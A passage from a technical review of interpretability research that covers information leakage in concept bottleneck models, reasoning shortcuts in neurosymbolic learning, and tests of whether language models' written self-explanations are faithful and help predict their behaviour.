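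To test the penalty, the researchers left some image properties off the concept list and measured how much the scores revealed about those properties. The table gives this leakage as a percentage of the total uncertainty about the omitted properties, along with task accuracy.

| Task | Leakage, standard model | Leakage, strongest penalty | Accuracy, standard model | Accuracy, strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
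| Object shape (MPI3D) | 28.1 | 0.0 | 99.9 | 24.9 |
| Object shape (Shapes3D) | 18.1 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 30.1 |
| Everyday photographs (CIFAR-10) | 18.5 | 17.6 | 73.8 | 70.5 |
| Bird species | 3.8 | 2.4 | 77.6 | 73.5 |
| Animals (AwA2) | 1.4 | 0.7 | 91.1 | 88.7 |

Concept accuracy changed by no more than half a percentage point, so the penalty left the information about the concepts largely intact. The falls in accuracy on the two shape tasks show how much the standard models had relied on leakage. Those models identified nearly every shape, although their concepts were enough to identify only about a quarter of the shapes in one dataset and 30% in the other. The penalty was much less effective on the real photographs in CIFAR-10, where it removed only a small part of the leakage.

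The scores also contained information irrelevant to the task. The standard model's scores on Shapes3D removed 20.6% of the uncertainty about the room's orientation, which was unrelated to the object's shape. Even the weakest penalty reduced that percentage to zero.

### Rounded scores and side channels

A simpler remedy is to round each score to 0 or 1 before the predictor receives it. Sparrows and bats then both get a 1 for wings, and the difference between their scores disappears. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested this with concepts that gave no information about the answer. Models were still highly accurate with unrounded scores, but their accuracy fell to around 50% with rounded ones, as it should. Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023) note in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* that rounding also lowers accuracy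 on the task.

Researchers disagree about whether rounding removes leakage completely. Parisini and colleagues say that models with rounded scores cannot leak, but they mean models with independent training, where the predictor learns only from the true concepts and so cannot learn a code. If the predictor learns from the encoder's scores instead, rounding may not be enough. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts captured a surprising amount of information about images of digits. Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models*, also warn that irrelevant concepts can carry information after rounding. Rounding also does not help if a concept has acquired the wrong meaning.

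In 2022, Marton Havasi, Sonali Parbhoo and Finale Doshi-Velez proposed rounding the scores and recovering the lost accuracy through a side channel, a separate connection that carries further information from the input to the predictor. They also proposed models that account for dependencies between concepts. A side channel keeps the extra information out of the named scores. Sun and colleagues report that it raises accuracy but makes the model less interpretable and harder for people to correct. Koh and colleagues had foreseen the problem with corrections. If the side channel also carries information about bone spurs, changing the bone-spur score won't remove that information from the model's answer.

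### The case for some leakage

These remedies reduce accuracy most when the concept list leaves out something the task depends on. Parisini and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which none of the biopsy concepts describe. A joint model may then encode evidence of spread in its score for tumour grade. If a doctor corrected the grade, the recommendation could change for reasons unrelated to the grade.

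Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that most real concept lists are incomplete, and that few people will use a model that gives up much of its accuracy to avoid leakage. He proposes to control leakage instead of eliminating it. He calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions:

- **Sufficiency:** the part of the model that carries the extra information, R, contains everything about the answer that the concepts leave out. Formally, I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C).
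- **Localisation:** what each concept contributes to the answer stays in the part of the model that changes when a person corrects that concept.

To encourage both, he adds an intervention loss, which is the task loss after someone has replaced every concept score with its true value. If the corrections leave R unchanged and the predictor makes the best use of what it receives, this loss equals

H(Y | C, R) = H(Y | C) − I(Y; R | C)

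Training cannot change H(Y | C), so it can reduce the loss only by increasing I(Y; R | C), as sufficiency requires. Localisation has no such proof, but Espinosa Zarlenga suggests that it follows from neural networks' tendency to learn simple solutions, since using a corrected score is simpler than encoding the same concept again elsewhere.

He tested the idea on the birds with only 22 of the 112 concepts. He trained one leaky model with the intervention loss and gave it 500 unnamed scores alongside the 22 named ones. It identified 73.3% of the birds, compared with 47.6% for an independent model without the extra scores. The two models recognised the concepts about equally well. The leaky model also had higher accuracy on average as the researcher corrected more and more of the concepts.

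Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five scores that each predictor weighted most heavily for each species. On average, the leaky model and the independent model shared 4.3 of the five, almost as many as two independent models with different random seeds (4.5). Without the intervention loss, the overlap was only 2.0. The leaky model therefore seems to have used the named concepts much as the independent model did, while also using other information.

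Espinosa Zarlenga concedes that the concepts then explain the model's answers only in part, but replies that this is true of any model with an incomplete list, whether it leaks or not. But if a model computes its answer only from 22 rounded concepts, a person who knows those concepts can learn nothing more about the model's answer from the photograph. The explanation is therefore complete in the sense of Jia and colleagues, even though the concepts fail to determine the correct species. In the leaky model, they also fail to determine the model's own answer. A lender with such a model could be using postcodes through the unnamed scores, and the named concepts would not reveal it. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that such hidden shortcuts are a legitimate concern, but treats them as a problem of neural networks in general.

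A good response to corrections also doesn't prove that a model understands the concepts as people do. Parisini and colleagues studied concept embedding models, which represent each concept by two vectors, one for "present" and one for "absent". Correcting a concept selects one of the two. Researchers had previously found that these models identified birds about as well with 90% of the concepts removed, so much of their accuracy must come from other information in the vectors.

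Training often includes random corrections, which always select the vector that matches the true concept. Parisini and colleagues found that, in two of five datasets, the matching vector carried more information about the answer than the other vector. Correcting a concept could therefore improve an answer simply by selecting the more informative vector.

### Corrections that do harm

Espinosa Zarlenga later co-authored a paper showing that his two conditions are not enough. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) proves that corrections can do arbitrarily large harm even when localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds almost exactly.

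An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose that half of all birds have a crest, and that the correct answer is whether a bird has one. The encoder gets the crest wrong in one photograph in ten, equally often for birds with and without crests. An unnamed score marks exactly those photographs, and the predictor reverses the crest score whenever it finds the mark, so its answer is always right. If a person corrects the crest scores, the marks remain and the predictor reverses the corrected scores too, making the model wrong on one photograph in ten. Yet both conditions hold, because the true crest fully determines the answer and the mark alone gives no information about it.

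The intervention loss would discourage this predictor, but it covers only the case where a person has corrected every concept. In practice, people may check a few concepts out of hundreds. Verghese and colleagues trained models on the birds with 80 different lists of 50 concepts, then corrected the concepts one at a time in 512 random orders. With the intervention loss, correcting all 50 concepts reduced the average task loss. But in 91.2% of the orders, the average loss was higher at some point along the way than before any correction.

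They therefore added another penalty, which applies whenever correcting one more concept increases the task loss:

max(0, loss after the correction − loss before it)

This reduced the share of orders with a harmful point from 91.2% to 51.4%, and accuracy stayed at about 78%. The harm was usually small. The largest increase in average loss along the way was typically 0.0054 with the intervention loss alone and 0.0004 with both penalties. But these figures average over many photographs, so a correction that hardly changes the average could still make a right answer wrong for a particular bird. Harm was also greater when the concept list left out more of what the task required, which is when Espinosa Zarlenga considers leakage most useful.

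## Correct answers from concepts with the wrong meaning

Standard concept bottleneck models learn from data in which people have labeled every concept. These labels are expensive, so other models learn concepts from correct answers alone. Many of these models are neurosymbolic, meaning a neural encoder supplies the concepts and a logical rule computes the answer from them. A self-driving car, for example, might use the rule "stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light". Its training data contain dashcam images and correct decisions, but no record of which images show pedestrians.

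The car can then learn to report a red light whenever it detects either a red light or a pedestrian. It stops whenever it should, so its task loss is as low as possible, but when it stops for a pedestrian its explanation is "red light". In *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023) call it a reasoning shortcut when a model reaches the lowest possible loss with concepts that differ from the true ones. If an ambulance reuses the car's concepts with a rule that lets it pass red lights in an emergency, it may drive on when there are pedestrians in the road.

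Rounding the concept scores can remove leakage but not a shortcut. The false explanation also passes the tests for sufficiency and necessity, as in the lender's bottleneck.

### Two symbols and sixteen assignments

XOR ("exclusive or") is a small example. It gives 1 if two concepts differ and 0 if they are the same. Suppose each input is an image of two symbols, and each symbol stands for 0 or 1. The training data contain all four combinations with their correct answers. The model is given the XOR rule but no labels for the symbols.

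| True concepts | Correct answer | Concepts that give this answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 or 1, 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 or 1, 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0, 1 or 1, 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 1 or 1, 0 |

An unrestricted encoder processes both symbols together, so it can use either option for each of the four inputs. This gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 concept assignments with zero loss, only one of which is intended. One shortcut outputs 0, 0 when the symbols match and 0, 1 when they differ, so the first concept never changes and the second is the answer. More data would not help, because the training data already includes every combination.

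An encoder that processes each symbol separately has much less freedom. For each symbol, it can report the true value, swap 0 and 1, or always report the same value. The last option fails, because the correct answer changes with the symbol but the model's answer would not. Swapping 0 and 1 for only one symbol makes every answer wrong. Swapping them for both leaves every answer unchanged:

(1 − c₁) XOR (1 − c₂) = c₁ XOR c₂

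Two assignments therefore remain, the intended one and the one with both concepts swapped. One labelled concept value determines which the model learns. If a person marks the first symbol in a single image as 1, an encoder that matches this label cannot swap the first concept, so it cannot swap the second either. For the unrestricted encoder, the same label fixes only one of the four combinations and leaves eight assignments possible.

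Marconato and colleagues tested a version with three symbols, in which the answer is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. An unrestricted encoder has 65,536 zero-loss assignments. They trained three kinds of neurosymbolic model until they had 30 of each with near-minimal loss, and every one had learned a shortcut. When the models instead applied one shared encoder to each symbol separately, none learned a shortcut. Even swapping 0 and 1 everywhere fails with three symbols, because it reverses the answer.

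The results were similar when the models had to add two handwritten digits. Between 83% and 100% of the models with unrestricted encoders learned shortcuts, but none of the models that processed the digits separately did. An encoder that processes each digit separately has to recognise a 4 as 4, for instance, because two 4s must add up to 8.

### Counting shortcuts for a known rule

The same reasoning gives a general count. Let g be the true concepts of an input, α(g) the concepts that the encoder reports, and β the rule. An assignment α has zero loss if

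β(α(g)) = β(g)

for every combination g in the training data. The number of shortcuts is the number of assignments that meet this condition, minus one for the intended assignment. If the encoder is unrestricted and every combination occurs in the data, the number of zero-loss assignments is

Π n_y^(n_y)

where n_y is the number of concept combinations that lead to answer y, and the product runs over all answers. For XOR, this is 2² × 2² = 16. Marconato and colleagues proved the result under two assumptions, namely that the input determines the true concepts and that the true concepts determine the answer.

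The number of shortcuts depends on the rule, the combinations in the data, the training loss and the design of the encoder, so a remedy could target any of these four. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries in the rule, such as the interchangeable roles of pedestrians and red lights. Other rules allow an empty solution. For example, a model can satisfy "if there is a pedestrian, stop" by never reporting a pedestrian. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) treats this as a separate kind of shortcut, which causes the most trouble when the training data include few correct answers.

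One change to the loss is a reconstruction penalty, which requires another network to redraw the input from the concepts and from unnamed variables for details such as handwriting style. The encoder can then no longer give different combinations the same concepts, but it can still swap their concepts, so the count falls to Π n_y!, or four in the XOR case. The proof assumes that the networks keep concepts and style separate.

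When a model is trained on several tasks at once, the same concepts have to satisfy several rules. In one experiment, models saw only the digit pairs 0 and 1, 0 and 2, and 1 and 3. Models trained to predict only the sums could classify 0 as 1, 1 as 0, 2 as 1 and 3 as 4. This gives the correct sums of 1, 2 and 4, but the product of 0 and 2 comes out as 1 instead of 0. Products alone don't identify the digit 2, because it appears only with 0, and any digit times 0 is 0. The concepts' F1 scores were about 0% for models trained on sums alone, 38% to 78% for those trained on products alone, and at least 98% for those trained on both.

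Gaps in the data can create shortcuts even when the encoder processes each digit separately. For another addition task, Marconato and colleagues used only 16 of the 100 possible pairs of digits, all made up of two even digits or two odd ones. Each even pair combined 0, 2 or 4 with 6 or 8. A model could therefore report 0, 2 and 4 as one too high and 6 and 8 as one too low, and still get the sums right. For example, it would report 4 and 8 as 5 and 7, which also add up to 12.

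The table shows concept F1 scores on this task for three neurosymbolic methods. The entropy term rewards a model for using all concept values about equally often.

| Added to the training | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic tensor networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Reconstruction | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Entropy term | 0.1 | 0.1 | 53.9 |
| Labels for the digits 4 and 9 | 0.1 | 21.5 | 0.2 |
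| Labels and reconstruction | 1.9 | 61.5 | 0.2 |
| Labels and entropy term | 88.0 | 41.5 | 98.6 |
| All three | 96.2 | 47.2 | 98.5 |

In theory, the labels alone are enough to determine every digit. Once the model recognises 4 correctly, the sums determine 6 and 8, and these determine 0 and 2. Recognising 9 determines the other odd digits in the same way. But the theorem applies only to models that minimise the loss on both the answers and the labels, which training often failed to do. The semantic-loss models predicted sums with F1 scores above 99% in every row, even though their concepts scored 61.5% at best. They use a separate neural layer to predict the sum, which probably makes it easier to predict correct sums from wrong concepts.

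Shortcuts also appeared in photographs of real traffic. The model had to determine 21 concepts from each scene, such as whether the road was clear, and infer whether the car could move forward, stop, turn left or turn right. DeepProbLog, which guarantees that its answers obey the rule, scored 71.4% for actions but only 39.4% for concepts. It reported the same combination of concepts for some actions, whatever the scene contained. Concept labels raised the concept score to 60.5% and lowered the action score to 68.2%. The labels did not help with left turns because many of them wrongly marked the relevant concepts as absent.

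### When the model learns the rule as well

In many applications nobody can write down the rule, so the model has to learn it along with the concepts. Bortolotti, Morettin and colleagues (2025) extended the theory to this case in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*. A learned rule can adapt to whatever names the encoder uses, as with the lender's shuffled reasons. The researchers therefore count a model as correct if its concepts match the true ones, apart from their order and the names of their values, and the learned rule reverses any such differences. Any other zero-loss combination of encoder and rule is a joint reasoning shortcut.

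With a separate encoder for each symbol, XOR has no joint shortcuts. Each encoder can still swap 0 and 1, because the learned rule can adapt. For example, if only one encoder swaps them, the rule becomes "1 if the concepts are the same". All four solutions count as correct, including the double swap that was a shortcut under the fixed rule. The theory's guarantee is therefore weaker when the model learns the rule. A concept named "pedestrian" may be on when there is no pedestrian, and only a comparison with labelled examples can reveal this.

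Without separate encoders, most solutions are shortcuts. A rule that outputs 0 for k of the four concept combinations allows k²(4 − k)² assignments, which gives 168 solutions across all 16 possible rules. Only eight have the intended meaning. Bortolotti and colleagues counted shortcuts on a task that asks whether the sum of two digits is odd. For the largest range of digits they examined, there were about 260,000 with a known rule and 5 × 10²⁰ with a learned one. Most of the extra shortcuts differ only in how the rule handles concept values that the encoder never produces, and about four million remain when these duplicates are removed.

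Their main theorem gives conditions under which training must find the right concepts and the right rule. It first requires that the task has no joint shortcuts in which the encoder always reports the same concepts for the same true combination. Every model with the lowest possible loss then has the intended meaning, if three assumptions hold:

- **The input determines the true concepts.** This fails if a parked van hides a pedestrian from the camera.
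- **The true concepts determine the answer.** This fails for the lender's file, in which one in ten northern borrowers did not repay.
- **Hedging between concepts lowers confidence.** If two concept combinations lead to different answers, splitting probability between them must make the model less sure of its top answer than the more decisive combination would alone.

The first two assumptions concern the data, so they are no harder to meet when the model learns the rule. The third concerns the part of the model that applies the rule. It holds for probabilistic logic systems such as DeepProbLog, and for versions of them that learn their rules. Bortolotti and colleagues proved it for ordinary concept bottlenecks only when the weights are large enough to make one answer nearly certain for each combination. The hardest requirement to meet is usually that no joint shortcuts exist, because a learned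 rule permits many more of them.

The researchers compared DeepProbLog, which had the correct rule, with a concept bottleneck that learned its own rule. Neither had concept labels. The table gives F1 scores as percentages. The last column shows how well the learned rule predicted the answers from the true concepts.

| Task | Model | Answers | Concepts | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of two digits | DeepProbLog | 98 | 99 | – |
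| Sum of two digits | Bottleneck | 98 | 99 | 100 |
| Whether the sum is odd | DeepProbLog | 99 | 43 | – |
| Whether the sum is odd | Bottleneck | 90 | 9 | 54 |
| Scenes of 3D shapes | DeepProbLog | 99 | 25 | – |
| Scenes of 3D shapes | Bottleneck | 99 | 19 | 1 |
| Driving | DeepProbLog | 69 | 44 | – |
| Driving | Bottleneck | 62 | 43 | 42 |

The sum of two digits is the only one of these tasks that provably has no joint shortcuts, and both models learned its concepts almost perfectly. But the bottleneck also needed a small entropy term in its loss to do so. Without that term, its concept score fell to 74% and its rule score to 37%, while its answer score stayed at 98%. A task without joint shortcuts is therefore not enough in practice to make a model learn the right concepts, perhaps because this bottleneck did not meet the third assumption. The driving results are harder to interpret because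 neither model came close to the lowest possible loss.

Whether a sum is odd depends only on whether each digit is odd or even, and the networks tended to merge the odd digits into one concept and the even digits into another. Bortolotti and colleagues showed how such a shortcut can fail on new data by omitting from training all pairs with an even digit followed by an odd one. On the remaining pairs, a model can represent odd digits as 1 and even digits as 0, then subtract the second digit's value from the first's. This gives the right answer for every training pair, but −1 instead of 1 for the omitted pairs.

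The bottleneck scored 99% on pairs like those in training and 1% on pairs missing from training. Training it on the correct answers for true concepts, to teach it the rule, left the score on missing pairs at 1%. Labels for every digit raised that score to 40%, because they corrected the concepts but did not constrain what the rule output for the missing pairs. Both kinds of supervision together raised it to 97%.

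All the bottlenecks in these digit and shape experiments already processed each object separately, which had been enough to remove the shortcuts from three-symbol XOR and from the addition of two digits when the rule was known. Concept labels further improved both the concepts and the rule. Adding reconstruction or an entropy term didn't help further, nor did combining both with contrastive learning, which trains a network to report the same concepts for altered versions of an image. With contrastive learning, the encoder merged fewer digits, but the concepts for the digits it kept apart still didn't have the right meanings.

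*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues, 2026), a review of this research, concludes that effective remedies that need little labelling are still an open problem. When the rule is known, a few well-chosen labels can help a lot. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) describes models that build their concepts around prototypes, with one labelled example for each concept. On the task with only even or only odd pairs, this method raised DeepProbLog's concept score from 4% to 96%. The theory behind it assumes that inputs with the same concept form clusters in the network's internal representation, so one label can stand for the whole cluster.

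## Written explanations given alongside the answer

A concept list limits an explanation to a few named properties. A language model's explanation in ordinary sentences can mention anything, including considerations that played no part in its answer. If the model writes the explanation after the answer, or with a separate part of the network, the explanation cannot affect the answer.

### Learning to write what people would write

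In 2018, Oana-Maria Camburu and colleagues published e-SNLI, a dataset for training models to explain their answers in writing. Each item has two sentences, and the model must decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. If the first is "A man is playing the guitar on stage" and the second is "A man is asleep", the answer is "contradiction", and a suitable explanation is that nobody plays the guitar while asleep. Annotators wrote explanations for every item.

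In one of the designs, the model gave its answer first and its explanation second. Training minimised a weighted sum of two losses:

α · [−ln p(correct answer)] + (1 − α) · [−Σ ln p(w_t)]

The model predicts each word w_t of the annotator's explanation from the words before it, and α balances the two losses. The second loss is low if the model gives a high probability to what the annotator wrote, regardless of how the model reached its answer.

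Training on such targets rewards plausible explanations, as with the lender's model that imitated its loan officers' letters, and can penalise true ones. If the officers wrote "income" and the model gives that word a probability of 0.9, the loss for the word is 0.105. If the model gives "postcode" 0.9 and "income" 0.1, the loss is 2.303, even when the postcode is the real reason for its decision.

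In 2019, Camburu and colleagues looked for contradictions between a model's explanations. They took one explanation, wrote a statement contradicting it, and searched for a new second sentence that would make the model produce that statement. The model sometimes explained one answer by the presence of a dog in a scene and another by the absence of a dog from the same scene. The two explanations cannot both be true of the scene, but the model might still have based each answer on a different misreading. The contradictions therefore show that something is wrong, but not whether the fault is in the answers or the explanations.

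Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith tested whether a model's answers and explanations depend on the same information. They reasoned that if so, damaging that information should affect both. In the first test, they added random noise to the model's representation of the input and checked whether answers and explanations deteriorated at similar noise levels. In the second, they used gradients to find the words that mattered most for one output and checked whether those words also mattered for the other. T5 models that produced answers and explanations together did well on both tests. The researchers treated passing as a minimum requirement, since an answer and an explanation can both depend on the word "asleep" and still use it in different ways.

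### Explanations that give away the answer

Hase and colleagues measured how much an explanation helps an observer predict the model's answer. Their observer was usually a second language model trained to stand in for a person. Researchers still use this method, for example in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026).

The measure had to discount explanations that help only by giving the answer away, such as "We refused the loan because we decided not to approve it". Throwing out every explanation that reveals the answer would be too strict, because good ones, such as "Income below our minimum", often reveal it too.

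Leakage-adjusted simulatability, or LAS, is a compromise. An explanation counts as leaking if the observer can predict the model's answer from the explanation alone, without the input. Hase and colleagues then gave the observer the input as well, and measured how much the explanation improved its accuracy in the leaking cases and in the others. The score is the plain average of the two gains:

LAS = ½ (gain where the explanation leaks + gain where it does not)

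Suppose that 90 out of 100 explanations leak. The observer's accuracy rises from 60% to 100% in those cases and falls from 60% to 50% in the other ten. The overall gain is 35 percentage points, but the LAS is only 15 because the ten cases count as much as the ninety. Leaking explanations still have half the weight in the score, so the adjustment weakens but does not remove the incentive to state the answer. On e-SNLI and a set of commonsense questions, one method that Hase and colleagues tried scored about as well as human-written explanations.

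### Predicting the answer to a similar case

Asking about a different input avoids most of this problem. Mayne, Kang and colleagues did this in their study of 18 recent models. Their cases came from seven datasets covering heart disease, diabetes, the return of breast cancer, income, employees leaving their jobs, bank marketing and dilemmas for self-driving cars.

For each case, a model gave one of two answers and an explanation. The researchers then found a second case that differed from the first in at most two features, and got the model's answer to it. (They built the pairs of car dilemmas separately.) They used 1,000 pairs from each dataset, 7,000 in all. Five language models predicted the answer to the second case, once without the explanation and once with it. The predictors had the original answer both times, so an explanation that only repeated it would give them no new information.

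The measure is called Normalized Simulatability Gain (NSG):

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The NSG is 1 if the explanations make every prediction correct, 0 if they leave overall accuracy unchanged, and negative if they lower it. For GPT-5.2, the predictors' accuracy rose from 72.5% to just over 82%, a gain of 9.55 points out of a possible 27.5, so the NSG is 34.7%. The table shows results for some of the models. The last column gives the share of cases in which all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation.

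| Model | Accuracy without (%) | Accuracy with (%) | NSG (%) | All five wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7 | 69.5 | 11.0 | 15.1 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2 | 81.4 | 35.6 | 7.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0 | 81.1 | 34.9 | 6.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5 | 82.1 | 34.7 | 7.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0 | 81.4 | 28.4 | 6.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6 | 79.7 | 28.4 | 7.8 |

NSG rose steadily with size among the Qwen models but did not clearly vary with size among the commercial models. The small Gemma 3 4B had the highest score, 36.5%. Longer reasoning before the answer hardly raised NSG. The Qwen models' short explanations for users helped predictors more than their full reasoning, which was about five times as long.

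The last column includes cases that the predictors would have got wrong anyway, so it probably overstates the harm. In the breast cancer cases, such errors were 1.83 times as likely when only one of the two patients had received radiation therapy. In the income cases, they were no more likely when the two people differed in race, sex or age. The researchers conclude that most of the failures came from the difficulty of describing technical factors rather than from attempts to hide bias.

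Mean NSG differed greatly between subjects. It was 42.8% for diabetes but only 6.0% for the car dilemmas, where the explanations of several small models made predictions worse (Gemma 3 12B scored −30.4%). Some errors are unavoidable, because models do not always give the same answer to the same question. But most of the shortfall has some other cause, since a predictor that always knew a model's most likely answer would have scored 77.8% for Qwen 3 32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B.

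A good NSG does not prove that an explanation names the real cause. In the lender's file, everyone with a low income lives in the south and everyone with a high income lives in the north. If the model refuses a southerner because of her postcode but the letter gives her low income as the reason, a predictor who believes the letter will expect the model to approve applicants with high incomes. That prediction is correct for every real record in the file. Only an invented southerner with a high income would show that the letter is false. Mayne, Kang and colleagues preferred real records because invented ones can be impossible. When they tried an earlier method of altering cases, it produced a breast cancer patient in her thirties who had gone through menopause at 40 or later.

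NSG can also fall when a model starts to act more consistently. *Self-CTRL* (2026) trained a model to follow the rules it had stated. Predictors who had not read the rules then predicted 78.5% of its answers correctly, up from 73.0%, so the rules had less room to improve predictions. NSG therefore works best for comparing explanations of the same behaviour.

The predictors in these tests were language models. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) ran a similar test with human participants as well. According to Mayne, Kang and colleagues, Hong and Roth also found that explanations helped.

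### Finding the point where the answer changes

People can also ask a model what would have changed its answer. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (Madsen, Chandar and Reddy, 2024) describes a test in which Llama 2, an early open model from Meta, judged a candidate with a biology degree unsuitable for a senior software job. When the researchers asked for a small edit to the résumé that would reverse the decision, the model changed the degree to computer science. They then submitted the edited résumé in a new conversation, so that the earlier exchange could not influence the model, and it accepted the candidate.

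The explanation had passed a "self-consistency check", but explanations often failed it. The largest version of Llama 2 gave reliable counterfactuals for film reviews but not for the other three tasks. Mistral and Falcon, two other models of that period, did better with other kinds of explanation.

An edit can pass this check and still reveal very little. If a lender's model would approve an applicant at an income of $31,000, telling her that an income of a million dollars would have been enough is true but useless. A good counterfactual has to be valid, meaning it changes the answer, and minimal, meaning no smaller edit would change it.

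Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, tested both properties on tasks small enough to check completely. In the simplest task, a model judged from age and education whether an American earned more than $50,000. The 80 ages and 24 levels of education gave 1,920 combinations, so the researchers could get the model's answer for every one and find exactly where it changed. The other tasks concerned house prices and heart disease.

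They tested seven models, which are now old, including GPT-4.1 and OpenAI's reasoning model o3. When they asked only for a counterfactual, the models' edits were nearly always valid but much too large. To raise a house's price above $1.5 million, in 46% of cases o3 proposed the largest house in the dataset, with four floors, four bathrooms, five bedrooms and 10,000 square feet. On average, models found a minimal counterfactual only 2.9% of the time.

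The researchers then asked for the smallest edit that would change the answer. The edits became much smaller, but most no longer changed the answer. On the income task, the share of valid edits fell from 97% to 36%. Models found a minimal counterfactual in 14.9% of cases on average, and no model exceeded 32% on any task.

Answers too unstable to have a clear boundary do not explain these failures. When the researchers reworded the income question in 50 ways for Llama 3.3 70B, 91.4% of its invalid edits failed under every wording. An inability to tell which of two edits was smaller does not explain the failures either. Some models did struggle with this, but o3 picked the nearest of four alternatives every time and still failed at the main task.

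In the 30 examples of DeepSeek-R1 70B's written reasoning that Mayne, Kearns and colleagues read, the model compared possible edits but never considered how it would answer the edited question. It often wrote as if the decision belonged to another model that it could not examine. Telling the model to predict its own answers raised the share of valid edits only from 21.4% to 23.3%.

These results are compatible with the gains in NSG, because the two tests require different knowledge. Mayne, Kang and colleagues put numbers into broad bands, such as ages 40 to 50, so their predictors mainly needed to know which features mattered and in which direction. A minimal counterfactual requires the precise value at which the answer changes. Knowing that larger houses cost more is not enough to find the size at which a particular model starts answering "above $1.5 million".

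### Why explanations help at all

Mayne, Kearns and colleagues point out that ordinary training does not reward models for learning about themselves. Pretraining rewards knowledge of the outside world, and later stages never reward a model for predicting what it would do in a separate conversation. It may therefore seem surprising that explanations help with prediction.

One reason a model's explanation can match its answer is that both draw on the same knowledge. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy note that a model could give faithful explanations without knowing anything about itself if it imitated people well enough in both its decisions and its explanations. For instance, a model may have learned from medical texts that heart disease becomes more common with age. It can use this fact both to make a diagnosis and to explain it, and the two will agree even if the explanation was not based on the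 computation behind the diagnosis. Imitation works only for reasons that people commonly give, so it would not reveal a lender's reliance on postcodes.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues tested how much of the benefit was specific to each model by replacing its explanations with those of models from other families that had given the same answer. The table shows NSG with each kind of explanation for the top three models in each family.

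| Family | NSG, own explanations (%) | NSG, other models' explanations (%) | Second as a share of first (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2 | 31.2 | 91 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0 | 33.2 | 95 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9 | 31.7 | 88 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2 | 28.0 | 93 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9 | 30.2 | 92 |

About nine-tenths of the benefit therefore remained when the explanation came from a different model. The predictors must have benefited mostly from information that any capable model could supply after reaching the same answer, such as which features usually matter in similar cases.

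The remaining tenth appeared in all five families. In one example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon quit. GPT-5.2's explanation emphasised how recently she had joined, while Sonnet's emphasised a low salary for her age and education. For a second employee, who had a higher degree and had been at the company for longer, GPT-5.2 predicted that she would stay and Sonnet that she would leave. All five predictors got each model's answer for her right when given that model's own explanation, and wrong when given the other model's.

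Later training also seems to matter. Mayne, Kang and colleagues measured NSG at successive stages of training for Olmo 3, a family of open models. NSG stayed flat or declined during pretraining, then generally rose as the developers trained the models to act as assistants and to solve problems with checkable answers. Neither kind of training directly rewards faithful explanations. The pattern suggests that knowledge from pretraining does not fully account for NSG, although the evidence comes from only one family of models.

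### Privileged access

Mayne, Kang and colleagues see the advantage of a model's own explanations as evidence of privileged access, meaning the model can use information about itself that an outside observer lacks. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) compares this to hunger, which people notice without watching their own behaviour. Part of the advantage may come from the reasoning that many of the models wrote before responding, but the Gemma models, which did not reason first, still had an advantage of 1.7 percentage points.

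A less demanding interpretation is that the same tendencies shape a model's predictions and its explanations. If GPT-5.2 tends to associate short employment with quitting, for example, that can affect both without the model inspecting its own computation. The other models in the comparison were explaining their own answers, not the first model's, and had no record of how it had judged other cases. The comparison shows that explanations contain information about the model that wrote them, but a well-informed outsider might have been able to supply the same information.

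A stricter test gives the outsider the same evidence as the model. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) ran such a test on temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. A model wrote a sentence and then estimated its own temperature, and other models estimated it from the same prompt and sentence. According to *In-Context Neurofeedback*, the model had no advantage over the others. If the prompt asked for a "crazy" sentence, it generally reported a high temperature whatever the real setting was, so it seems to have judged by the style of the text, which the other models could also see.

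Other tests train two models on the same evidence. In *Looking Inward* (2024), Felix Binder and colleagues trained one model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and trained a second model to predict the first from the same records of its behaviour. The first model's predictions were more accurate. The researchers behind the temperature test doubt that this shows privileged access, because they found that models are better at predicting models similar to themselves, and every model is most similar to itself. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes the advantage to a model's access to its own learned abstractions, but does not regard it as evidence that the model is aware of its own processing.

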